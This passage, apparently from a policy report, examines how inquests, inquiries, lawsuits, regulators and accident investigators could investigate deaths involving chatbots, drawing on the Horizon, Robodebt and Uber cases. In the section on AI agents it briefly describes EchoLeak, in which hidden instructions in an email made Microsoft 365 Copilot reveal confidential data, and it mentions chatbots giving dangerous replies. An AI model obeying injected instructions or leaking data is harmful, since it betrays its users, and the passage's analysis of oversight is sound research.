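Investigators of older systems also had to work from a company's records. ICL Pathway, now part of Fujitsu, supplied the Post Office's Horizon accounting software. Its support staff opened a ticket for each fault they investigated and described recurring faults in documents called Known Error Logs. John Simpkins, who worked in support, told the public inquiry that his team could show the person running a branch how to work around a problem but could not change the software, which was another team's job (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *17 January 2024* (2024)). So a branch could be working again while the underlying fault remained.

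The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry appointed an independent expert, Charles Cipione of the consulting firm AlixPartners, to explain the system to non-specialists and identify patterns in the early problems. *Expert Witness Report of Charles Cipione* (Cipione, 2022) describes about three months' work with a team, mostly on documents from Fujitsu. In oral evidence (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2022), he said they had read all the Known Error Logs and monthly management reports, but there were too many tickets to read in full, so they looked for those relevant to each theme.

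Cipione found that branches repeatedly had trouble balancing their accounts, and that this "directly degraded the accounting integrity" of Horizon. The imbalances had several causes. He also criticised the training and the helpdesk, though he thought the support staff handling tickets were earnest and overwhelmed. He told the inquiry he was "troubled" by his findings, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry's expert IT witness 'troubled' by his findings*.

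Cipione acknowledged the limits of his evidence. He had the supplier's account but not the Post Office's, and he examined only the original version of Horizon, which branches used until about 2010. A High Court judgment had already confirmed in 2019 that Horizon was prone to error (Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal*). Cipione added evidence of how much the supplier's own staff had written down while the system was being installed in 1999 and 2000.

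That timing matters because the High Court later held, in 2007, that a shortfall of £22,963.34 at Lee Castleton's branch was "real, not illusory", as Post Office Scandal's *Ecce Chambers* recounts. Castleton went bankrupt. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone gave them a reason to doubt it, and Castleton did not have Fujitsu's records, where he could have looked for one.

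Rod Ismay, who wrote the Post Office's internal review in 2010, agreed at the inquiry that he had been asked to present "one side of the coin". Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report* adds that, when the Post Office could find no error behind a loss, it assumed that the person running the branch was responsible. A chatbot provider could make the same mistake by treating the absence of a known fault as proof that the user was to blame.

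Fault records would probably be less revealing for a chatbot than they were for Horizon. Subpostmasters rang the helpdesk when their accounts did not balance, but a user whose chatbot has agreed that her family would not understand may be satisfied with the reply and so not complain. Filter alerts are a better place to look because they do not depend on the user noticing a problem.

### Robodebt and the paper trail

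The software behind Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised debts against benefit claimants between 2015 and 2019, used no AI, and its method was easy to describe. The royal commission concentrated on who had known that the method was unlawful.

Officials took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the figures differed, the claimant had to prove they had not been overpaid. For example, a student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then claim benefits in the second half, when she earns nothing. Averaging would give her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she truthfully declared none, so the system would calculate a debt she did not owe. The law required officials to use her actual income in each fortnight. The government unlawfully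 claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people in this way.

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the commission and reported in July 2023. She could have established the averaging error from a few claimants' files, but to find out how it had lasted four years she had to trace the legal advice through government. In December 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards said that no new legislation was needed. Holmes found that Morrison, who later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. He rejected the finding.

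The pattern continued once the scheme was running. Holmes found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated complaints about the scheme in 2017. In 2018 an outside law firm wrote a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and officials left it as a draft.

The evidence for this was in the differences between successive versions of documents, and no examination of the software could have uncovered it. An investigator who wants to know why a provider released a model, or why it did not call the police about a user, should likewise ask for drafts and internal objections as well as the final assessment. Legal privilege may be a greater obstacle with a company, because a government can waive its privilege for an inquiry it set up, but an AI company that is being sued has little reason to.

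### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had recorded what its sensors detected, how its software classified the object, and when. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used these records to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

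| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | The software labels her a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and keeps changing the label |
| 1.2 | The software labels her a bicycle moving into the car's path |
| 0.2 | The car begins to slow and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | The human operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 39 miles an hour |

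The car approached at 45 miles an hour, a speed at which it would cover more than 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. The question was why the software had not used that time. It could recognise someone as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. It assumed that Herzberg was travelling along the next lane in the same direction as the car when it labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle, and that she was standing still when it labelled her an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded the record of where she had been, so it never recognised that she was walking across the road.

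By the time the software in Uber's self-driving SUV recognised the danger, it was too late to brake safely (WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*). Uber had also programmed the software to wait a second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

Although investigators had a very precise record of what the software did, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and weak state oversight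 as contributing factors.

The recorded data could also be replayed. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements with its own emergency braking switched on, and the car avoided her in 17 of them. Both companies had an interest in the results, but anyone with the same data and software could have checked them. Such a check would be much harder for a chatbot whose provider had deleted the log.

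People could read the record from Uber's car afterwards because its engineers had chosen "vehicle" and "bicycle" as categories, but the internal calculations of the language model behind a chatbot are mostly long lists of numbers without such labels. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the provider may keep it. Ezell and colleagues regard this written reasoning as valuable evidence but warn that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

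### When the system can act

An AI agent is a system that does things as well as answering questions. It may search the web, send emails or buy goods with little supervision. Ezell and colleagues think that existing databases of AI incidents, which rely mainly on news reports and voluntary submissions, cannot explain why an agent caused harm. They divide the possible causes into three groups:

- system factors, such as the training data, the hidden instructions or the code that connects the model to other software;
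- contextual factors, such as an unclear request or a web page that contains malicious instructions;
- cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks, misunderstands or wrongly carries out something, though they do not claim that it thinks as a person does.

The groups are meant to suggest what to look for. Suppose an agent that manages a patient's prescriptions orders the wrong dose. If the pharmacy's website showed an old price list with the doses jumbled, the context was part of the cause. If the page was correct and the agent misread it, the error was cognitive. If the developer had changed the code connecting the agent to the website the day before, the cause may lie in the system. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs a copy of the page as it appeared at the time, the agent's outputs and a log of recent changes.

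Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep complete records of every input to and output from each part of an agent, with times and version numbers. They also want records of how the agent used each outside tool, including errors and, for example, the contents of a shopping basket before and after. For severe incidents, investigators should be able to run the same version of the model, if necessary at the company's offices. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public advisories do not explain why the model had followed the instructions.

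Several companies may hold parts of the record. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that the company running an agent can best show how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, while the company behind the tool may know more about the tool's effects. An agent may also finish its work well before the harm appears, so its logs may have to be kept for a long time afterwards. In the prescription example, the patient might fall ill weeks after the order.

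These proposals are sensible, but Ezell and colleagues mostly had specialist investigators and regulators in mind. An ordinary coroner could use perhaps half of what they list. The timestamped chat log, hidden instructions, stored memory and filter alerts will usually provide most of the technical evidence on whether a system contributed to a death. The provider can supply these as documents, with a signed statement that names the model version and explains in plain language what the filter did and how staff responded. In principle, a Schedule 5 notice can require both the documents and the statement.

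Random seeds, training data and access to the model mainly help to explain why the system behaved as it did, which is slow and expensive work. Cipione needed a team for three months just to review documents, and the NTSB spent 20 months on a single crash. The local authority that pays for a coroner's service is unlikely to fund anything similar. Repeated trials are an exception, because generating a few hundred replies costs very little if the provider still has the right version of the model. A university researcher could run them if the coroner had obtained the log and the hidden instructions.

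Even basic evidence is harder to gather when the system is an AI agent, because the coroner may have to request records from three or four companies and reconcile their timestamps. An expert would probably have to put the records in order before anyone could question a witness about them.

A coroner who relies on a provider's signed statement is trusting the provider to describe its own product accurately. The Post Office expressed confidence in Horizon for years while Fujitsu's tickets recorded problems with it. The coroner can guard against this with fairly little effort by asking for the original alerts and staff notes on the one account in question. These are unlikely to fill more than a few pages, and the family's lawyer can compare them with the statement.

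## What happens to the recommendations

Coroners and inquiry panels cannot order a company to change its product, so prevention depends on how people respond to their warnings. Coroners give these warnings in prevention of future deaths reports, while inquiry panels make recommendations, mostly to governments.

### When a coroner must report

Coroners and juries in England and Wales could once add proposals for preventing similar deaths to an inquest's findings. In 1980 Parliament's rules replaced this with a power, for coroners alone, to write to someone who might act, and in 2013 the power became a duty, according to *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision*. The Chief Coroner's 2026 guidance, in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths*, explains the duty's two conditions. Something in the investigation must make the coroner concerned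 about a risk of other deaths, which is a fairly low threshold. The coroner must also believe that someone should act to reduce that risk. Two coroners could reasonably disagree about the second condition on the same facts, and in deciding whether it is met, they may consider whether the recipient is at all likely to act.

A coroner can report a risk even if it played no part in the death under investigation. The coroner for the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people, could therefore write about the survivors' need for mental health support. Charlotte Leader's coroner could likewise have reported on ChatGPT's replies if they had seemed dangerous. But coroners do not have to look for such risks, and should not lengthen an inquest to hear evidence about them. In practice, a coroner is likely to report on a chatbot only if the conversation is already in evidence.

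Strictly speaking, these reports should not contain recommendations. The coroner describes the concern and leaves the remedy to the recipient. The coroner may propose a review but not suggest its outcome. For example, a coroner could tell OpenAI that ChatGPT had given dangerous information to a boy who claimed to be doing research, and ask the company to review how it handles such claims, but could not tell it to reject them all. Walker seems to have gone further when he asked the government to consider an independent regulator and new laws. The Chief Coroner (2025), Judge Alexia Durran, complained in her annual report that the press regularly writes about coroners' "recommendations" and so raises unrealistic expectations.

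An organisation can avoid a report by dealing with the danger before the inquest ends, because the coroner then has no reason to think that anyone should act. An AI company might tell the coroner that it had withdrawn the model involved. The coroner would need to know whether the replacement was safer, and repeated trials could help to show this. Even if it was safer, other companies' chatbots might have the same fault, and the coroner could write to a national body about them.

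### The duty to reply

A recipient has 56 days to reply, though the coroner can extend this. The reply must either give a timetable for action or explain why the recipient will take none, so a company can meet its legal duty without changing anything.

There is no penalty for failing to reply. Durran tells coroners that they would exceed their powers if they chased a missing reply or asked for more detail when a reply is vague, since "coroners are judges, not regulators". Coroners may tell the bereaved family, in neutral terms, that the recipient has broken the law, and copy the letter to the recipient. They may also pass a poor reply to someone who would find it useful, such as a regulator. A recipient cannot have a report withdrawn, even if the coroner accepts that it rests on a misunderstanding. It can only explain in its reply why it will take no action.

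Publicity is the remaining pressure on recipients to reply. The Chief Coroner normally publishes both reports and replies. Since the end of 2024 she has also published, roughly every six months, a list of recipients who missed the deadline. The first list in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) covers 25 reports. Seven of them had gone to the Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for policy on coroners, and one to Quora, a question-and-answer website. The next three lists covered twelve, nine and three reports, which suggests that recipients dislike being named, although coroners may also have granted more extensions.

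A reply can meet the duty to respond without adding much. When Andrew Bridgman reported on Oliver Gorman's death, the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (2026) answered a week late, apologised, and said that another department was responsible for online safety and would respond. That department did reply, but a coroner who writes to the wrong part of government can lose much of the 56 days allowed for a reply.

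### How many recipients reply

Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026) argues that the system works fairly well. Coroners issued 713 reports in 2024, and according to Durran only 16 (just over 2 per cent) still had a reply outstanding when she wrote her annual report. The firm concluded that major reform might not be necessary, but saw a risk of a "two-tier system" in which organisations that care about their reputation reply and others ignore the report without consequence.

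The Preventable Deaths Tracker, a searchable database founded by the epidemiologist Georgia Richards, gives a much worse picture. Patient Safety Learning quotes its finding that 1,495 reports, or 28 per cent of the total, had received no response, and another 741 had received only some of the responses due. Studies of particular kinds of death have found similar or larger gaps:

- *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022* examined 219 reports and found published replies from fewer than half of the recipients.
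- In *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants*, health service bodies had answered 51 per cent of the reports they received, and government bodies 29 per cent.
- Richards (2024), in *Deaths in the NHS*, found published replies to 67 per cent of reports at the best ambulance services and 35 per cent at the worst.
- Hill Dickinson's *The limits of PFD Reports* cites research in which 62 per cent of reports on maternal deaths had no response.

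The two sets of figures measure different things. The researchers mostly counted replies published on the judiciary's website, so a reply that a coroner received but nobody published looks like a missing one. Their figures also go back as far as 2013, long before anyone was named for failing to reply. Durran's office checked with every coroner area before it published its first list, so her figure is the better guide to how many recipients now obey the law. It may be slightly too low, since the first list covered only replies due by 13 December 2024 and so left out reports from the last weeks of the year. The researchers' figures are a better guide to how much the public can learn from the system.

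These findings are limited evidence of how technology companies respond. The study of anticoagulants included only four reports to private companies, and one of the companies had replied. All five recipients replied in Molly Russell's case, and Google replied in Leo Barber's.

### What the replies contain

A reply may not address the coroner's concern. *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services* summarises a 2023 study of 210 replies to 214 reports about mental health deaths between 2010 and 2020. The researchers found three common kinds of unhelpful reply. Some organisations wrote in general terms without addressing the problem, some cited existing policies that would not have prevented the death, and some blamed someone else. Meta's letter to Walker, which mostly listed what Instagram already did, resembles the second kind.

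Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?*, reviewed eight studies of coroners' reports on mental health and suicide. Coroners had raised the same concerns year after year, including poor communication between services, weak risk assessments and long waits. The reviewers thought the reports identified problems well, but they could not tell whether the reports prevented deaths, because no one tracks the outcomes.

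The repetition is discouraging but does not prove that reports are useless. If a hospital fixes a problem after one report, no further report appears, so successes are hard to see in the published record. A danger that a company removes before the inquest ends does not appear there. However, some of the changes that organisations describe would have happened anyway.

Researchers can also ask recipients what they did, but some may not answer. *What happens to coroners’ recommendations for improving public health and safety?* describes a survey of 153 organisations that had received coroners' recommendations in the Australian state of Victoria. Only 90 completed it, and organisations that had done nothing may well have been the least willing to say so.

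### Uneven and hard to find

Coroners differ in how often they report. They issued 654 reports in 2025, about one for every 60 inquests they concluded, according to *Coroners statistics 2025* (2026). Coroners in London reported after 3 per cent of inquests and those in the East Midlands after 1 per cent. Three coroner areas issued no reports. Some of the variation is reasonable, because different kinds of deaths occur in areas with large hospitals or prisons. But the decision also depends on the coroner's own opinion, so a death involving the same chatbot conversation could lead to a report in one city but not in another.

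Until recently, reports on a particular subject were also hard to find. The judiciary's website had categories for them, such as suicide or child death, but about 70 per cent of reports had no category. Government Events' *What can be learnt from coroners’ inquests and ‘Prevention of Future Deaths’* quotes Richards's finding that only one in five reports on suicides was in the suicide category.

*Automating Thematic Review of Prevention of Future Deaths Reports* (Osian, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) showed how much this can distort research. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) had searched by hand for reports on suicides of people aged 18 or under, and found 37 from January 2015 to November 2023. The 2025 study used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to read all 4,249 reports published between July 2013 and November 2023. The model identified 72 such deaths, 62 of them in the period the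 ONS search covered. The analysis took just over eight minutes.

To check the results, three psychiatrists read the 72 reports that the model had picked out and 72 that it had rejected, without knowing which were which. The model's classification matched their final judgement in 91 per cent of cases, or all but about 13 reports. Even if all 13 were wrongly included and came from the official study's period, 49 would remain, well above 37. The psychiatrists read only a small sample of the rejected reports, so the model may have missed others.

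The language model also sorted the coroners' concerns. Of the 72 reports, 41 were about missing or neglected procedures and only four were about internet content and controls. Most of the deaths happened before coroners could ask Ofcom for a child's records, and a coroner who has not seen what a child read online is unlikely to write to anyone about it.

In April 2026 the Chief Coroner stopped putting reports into categories, because the website now lets people search their full text. She said that a coroner's job was to issue reports, and that learning from them was up to government departments and others. Full-text search should help anyone who wants to know how often coroners mention AI. The old categories mostly described the kind of death, so a report about a chatbot would probably have been filed under suicide, if it had a category at all. The official statistics do not show how often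 AI comes up either, because they count reports by region and not by subject.

Some chatbot providers have received reports about other matters. Google was one of eight recipients of a report by Rogers (2023), in *Chloe Macdermott*, before Gritt wrote to it. Searching for a chatbot's name could miss relevant reports, because the Chief Coroner usually removes the names of websites that someone used to plan a death, which could include a chatbot, before a report is published. If removing such details would make a report unclear, she may publish only a short notice that it exists, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*.

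### Public inquiries

The Inquiries Act 2005 does not require anyone to reply to an inquiry's recommendations. Ministers usually respond anyway, but a technology company named in the report has less reason to.

Inquiries are also slow and expensive. In 2018 the National Audit Office, which examines government spending, found that 26 inquiries since 2005 had cost at least £239 million, or about £9 million each. The ten it studied in detail had taken an average of 40 months. The inquiry into Bloody Sunday, when British soldiers shot unarmed civilians in Londonderry in 1972, took 12 years and cost about £190 million. Some of the delay comes from treating witnesses fairly and reading every document, but it is a particular problem with AI because models are replaced quickly. GPT-4o, for example, lasted less than two years in ChatGPT. By the time an average inquiry reported on a chatbot, the model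 it had studied would probably have been withdrawn. The inquiry's advice on how companies test models and keep records would stay useful for longer than its advice on any one product.

In September 2024, a House of Lords committee reviewing how well the Act was working reported that governments often failed to carry out recommendations, including some they had accepted, and that this made disasters more likely to be repeated. The committee's chair, Lord Norton, said that "lessons learned" was a "vacuous" phrase if governments ignored or delayed recommendations. The Institute for Government, a think tank, had counted 68 inquiries between 1990 and 2017 and found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six.

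That same month, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommended that the government be legally required to keep a public record of recommendations by inquiries, coroners and parliamentary committees, and of what it had done about them. In 2025 the government began publishing an online record for inquiries that had reported since 2024. The record makes it easier to notice broken promises, but it relies on departments to describe their own progress and does not include coroners' reports.

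### Christchurch and Nova Scotia

New Zealand's government accepted all 44 recommendations of the Christchurch commissioners in principle in December 2020. In August 2024 a new government ended the joint programme for carrying them out. It said that 36 were complete or had become part of agencies' ordinary work, and that it would not proceed with the other eight. Those eight included a new national intelligence and security agency, one of the commissioners' most important proposals. Work that agencies have absorbed into their routine is hard for outsiders to check. Parliament made the largest change independently of the commissioners, when it banned most semi-automatic weapons within a month of the attack.

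To keep their 130 recommendations from being forgotten, the commissioners in Nova Scotia proposed a body to monitor them. The federal and provincial governments set one up in 2023 under a retired judge, Linda Lee Oland, and it publishes progress reports. Some recommendations were easy to carry out, such as declaring intimate partner violence an epidemic, which the provincial legislature did in September 2024. Others are expensive, such as replacing the RCMP's training academy by 2032 and requiring police recruits to take a three-year degree. Monitoring does not fund these changes, but it obliges governments to say publicly whether they are still working on them.

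### Do recommendations need legal force?

The 2009 fire at Lakanal House, a block of flats in south London, is perhaps the best evidence that warnings nobody can enforce fail. It killed six people. In 2013 the coroner, Frances Kirkham, wrote to the government asking it to review its guidance on fire safety in buildings. The minister replied that he expected to publish a new edition in 2016–17. It had still not appeared in June 2017, when Grenfell Tower burned. The minister had given the kind of reply the law requires, with a timetable, but nobody had the power or the duty to check whether he kept to it.

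Repeating a warning does not always help. In October 2025 lawyers for bereaved families asked the government for a public inquiry into a group of deaths linked to purchases made online. Their letter, published by the Molly Rose Foundation (2025), says that more than 100 people are known to have died in this way in five years, and that coroners had issued about 30 reports on the danger. Most of the reports had gone to government departments. The title of the Molly Rose Foundation's *Missed chances, lost lives* (2025) shows what the campaigners thought of the response. No coroner was responsible for putting the reports together, and each department could treat a report as routine correspondence.

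Publicity may also fail to move a company that has decided to defend its position. Sir Adrian Fulford's public criticism did not persuade X to take down the video of the bishop's stabbing.

Some recommendations have had an effect. Pinterest made dated commitments after Molly Russell's inquest, and the lists of organisations that miss the deadline for replying have become much shorter. Parliament has also turned some recommendations into law. After the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people, an inquiry recommended that venues be legally required to prepare for attacks. Figen Murray, whose son Martyn Hett died there, had begun campaigning for such a law before the inquiry reported, and Parliament passed it in April 2025. Jools' Law owes even more to a campaign, since Jools Sweeney's first inquest lasted less than half an hour. In both cases a bereaved mother pressed ministers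 for years, which few families are able to do.

The reports can therefore be useful, but they seldom achieve much on their own. They seem to work best when the recipient can fix the problem itself, cares about its reputation, and expects someone to follow up. AI companies are unusually well placed to fix problems themselves. A provider can change a chatbot's hidden instructions or adjust a filter within days, whereas the government had to rewrite national guidance to act on Kirkham's letter. If several coroners reported the same failure in the same model, the company would also find it harder to describe each death as an isolated misuse of its product.

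Lawsuits may have the opposite effect. A company being sued over similar deaths will probably have its lawyers draft the reply, since families' lawyers can read it on the judiciary's website. The company's lawyers are unlikely to let it admit that the chatbot was unsafe, even if its engineers have already begun to fix the fault.

A coroner can increase the pressure on a company a little by sending a copy of the report to Ofcom, as Gritt did in Leo Barber's case. Ofcom can ask the company what it has done, and can fine it if the fault also breaches the Online Safety Act. If the chatbot is not a regulated service, Ofcom has no such power, and the company's only legal duty is to respond to the coroner's report.

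## Lawsuits, regulators and accident investigators compared

A coroner can only ask an AI company to change its product, whereas a court can order the change and a regulator can fine the company. Some researchers want a permanent investigator for AI, like the one that examines transport accidents in the United States.

| | Inquest or public inquiry | US lawsuit | Regulator | Standing investigator |
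|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Coroner must, after certain deaths; minister may | Anyone with a legal claim, or a state's attorney general | The regulator | The investigator |
| Power to get records | Written demands, weak abroad | Discovery, including testimony under oath | Demands backed by large fines | Subpoenas, and help from the companies involved |
| Speed | Months to several years | Often years, unless the case settles | Incident reports within days | Usually one to two years |
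| Openness | Public hearings | Public trial, but most cases settle first | Reports mostly confidential | Evidence and report published |
| Expertise | Experts for the one case | Rival experts for each side | Permanent staff | Permanent staff and company engineers |
| Remedy | Warnings and recommendations | Compensation, penalties and court orders | Fines and orders | Recommendations |

### Discovery, settlement and secrecy

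In a US lawsuit, discovery lets each side obtain documents from the other and question its employees under oath before the trial, in sessions called depositions. A coroner in England can usually question a company's employees only at the inquest.

Joshua Enneking died in August 2025, and his mother is suing OpenAI. According to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, an account by her lawyers, ChatGPT had told him that describing an imminent suicide plan would lead to police intervention. On the day he died, he described his plans to it for hours, and nobody came. The lawyers allege that OpenAI had no system of human review. Only the company's documents and staff can show whether anyone there would have read what he wrote.

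Discovery can also be quick when a judge sees a need. Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets on 10 July 2026. On 13 October a federal judge ordered OpenAI to answer a limited set of requests on a faster schedule, and allowed Apple to question three people and a company representative (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026)).

The families suing over ChatGPT have had to wait longer. In November 2025 some of them asked California's courts to put their cases before one judge, predicting discovery of "terabytes" of data and depositions of many witnesses. OpenAI supported the request. Adam Raine's father and a bank suing in a separate case opposed it. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, coordinated 12 cases and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned, so nobody could ask the court to enforce a demand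 for documents in the meantime. In August the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the main disputes is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would free the company from strict product liability, the rule that makes a manufacturer pay for a defect even if it was not careless. The answer could decide many of the cases, but it would not establish whether a particular conversation contributed to a death.

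A lawsuit can also end before anyone has established the facts. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a woman's claim over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If the court agrees, it may never establish what effect ChatGPT had on the gunman. At an inquest, a company cannot end the hearing by showing that it broke no law.

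More often, the parties settle. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several lawsuits brought by families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, including one over the suicide of a Florida teenager. *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported that the companies did not disclose the terms. A family may have good reasons to accept a private settlement, such as needing the money or wanting questions about its child to end, but other parents learn little from it.

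Some cases reach a verdict. In March 2026, courts in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors (Bloomberg Government, *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms*, 2026). Before a trial, much of the evidence is usually secret because judges let companies mark documents as confidential during discovery. The family's lawyers can read a confidential internal email but need permission to show it to a journalist or a coroner.

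### Suits by US states

A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can act without a bereaved family's involvement and can demand records before suing. On 12 June 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Florida had already sued the company on 1 June, and eight more states sued on 14 October.

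The eight states' complaints against OpenAI share lawyers and long identical passages. They mainly accuse the company of telling the public that its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Iowa also makes a separate claim about how the company tested autonomous agents. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). OpenAI says it has strong protections for children and will keep improving them. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and all the allegations may concern events before then (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). The states replied that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous.

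The best argument for this route is the states' settlement with Meta. In August 2026, less than ten days into a trial over harm to children, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion. About $5 billion of that depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Meta also agreed to limit teenagers' use of its apps at night, distinguish children from adults more reliably and give parents more tools. Andrew Walker had raised concerns about the last two almost four years earlier, in his report on Molly Russell's death. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents, far more access than Walker had.

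Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes a researcher who expects the audit reports to stay confidential. The settlement may well protect more children than any inquest has, but it does not explain any child's death. Attorneys general are also politicians who choose their targets. Of the eight who sued OpenAI in October, seven are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026), and most of the states behind the June subpoena have not sued.

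### Regulators and incident reports

Regulators can question many companies at once without accusing any of them. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots. Lawmakers have also begun to require AI companies to report serious incidents. An official receiving these reports could notice, for example, that the same model was involved in deaths in Lyon and Dublin, which two coroners working separately would probably miss.

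One of the two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include some used in recruitment or medicine but not usually ordinary chatbots. Providers of these systems must report a death to national authorities within 10 days and most other serious incidents within 15. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, in most cases until December 2027.

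The other duty has applied since August 2025 to companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots. They must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed, sets a 10-day limit for reporting deaths. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, which seems wide enough to cover a suicide after a conversation with a chatbot. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, which coroners cannot do.

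Under the EU AI Act, the company is the first to judge whether its model was involved in a death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and a company that took the same view of a death in Europe might not report it. The Act does not require the AI Office to publish companies' reports or show them to the family.

California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful models, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But legislators designed the law for catastrophes. It covers, for example, a model that escapes its developer's control and injures someone, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or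 over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed or injured 35 other people, so that attack would not meet the threshold, and neither would one person's suicide. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although the office must publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines a safety incident similarly but allows only 72 hours to report one. Britain has no general law of this kind, so a coroner investigating a death involving a chatbot cannot assume that any authority already has a report on it.

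Regulators have expert staff and can make a company change its product, so they are clearly better placed than coroners to prevent further deaths. But they choose their own cases, and a family cannot require them to explain how a relative died.

### The accident investigators' model

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aircraft accidents in the United States and selected road, rail and marine accidents, including the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. It is independent of the agencies that regulate transport, so it can criticise them. It can issue subpoenas, but much of its technical knowledge comes from the companies involved.

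Under its "party system", the Board invites organisations whose staff or products were involved in an accident to lend it specialists. After a plane crash, for example, the manufacturer's engineers may help examine the wreckage. A party may not send lawyers or insurers' representatives, or publish information from the investigation without permission. It can propose conclusions, but the Board's own staff write the analysis. In 2018 the Board removed Tesla from an investigation of a fatal crash in California because the company had released information about it.

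The National Transportation Safety Board names a probable cause but does not decide liability, and federal law bars the use of any part of its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The bar does not cover its investigators' factual reports, so a family can still use much of the evidence. The rule is meant to let engineers speak more freely, since their company knows that a jury will not hear the Board's conclusion. An equivalent body for AI could have OpenAI's engineers explain how a safety filter worked, while a coroner might get only a statement checked by the company's lawyers.

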